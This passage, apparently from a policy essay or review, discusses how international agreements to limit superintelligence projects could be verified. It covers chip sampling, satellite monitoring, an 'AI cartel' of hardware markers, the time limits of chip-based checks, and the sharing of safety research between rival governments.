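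3. Developers keep records of their training runs, and inspectors check that snapshots from a sample of chips match them.

Inspectors can detect cheating by checking a small sample of chips. If a cheater used 1% of a country's registered chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But this sampling would miss any chips left off the register, and chips don't give off radiation that could help inspectors find them, as uranium does.

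Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe, partly because they want to control only superintelligence projects, not AI in general. They expect such a project to need huge data centres that satellites can see. Developers could keep these separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips would provide further checks. But companies now develop their most capable models as commercial products, so it may be hard to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. Satellite images can't show which of the two a data centre is running.

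Vaynman and Volpe propose a narrower agreement among leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel". Its members would give military AI distinct hardware or other markers so that others could tell it apart from civilian AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. The markers could make a military buildup easier to see, but they would not stop a company from losing control of a civilian model.

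Any system that relies on chips to detect cheating may also work for only a limited time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and Katzke and Futerman warn that developers might learn to spread one training run across many smaller sites. Either change would make cheating much harder to detect.

Rendall and colleagues therefore put more hope in safety research, which countries can share without a treaty. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a government that learned how to control one would have reason to publish the method. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. But Jeffrey Ding, whose study of such exchanges Hatz reviews, found that more complex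 safety technologies require closer cooperation and more trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information. Methods for controlling superintelligence would probably be complex.
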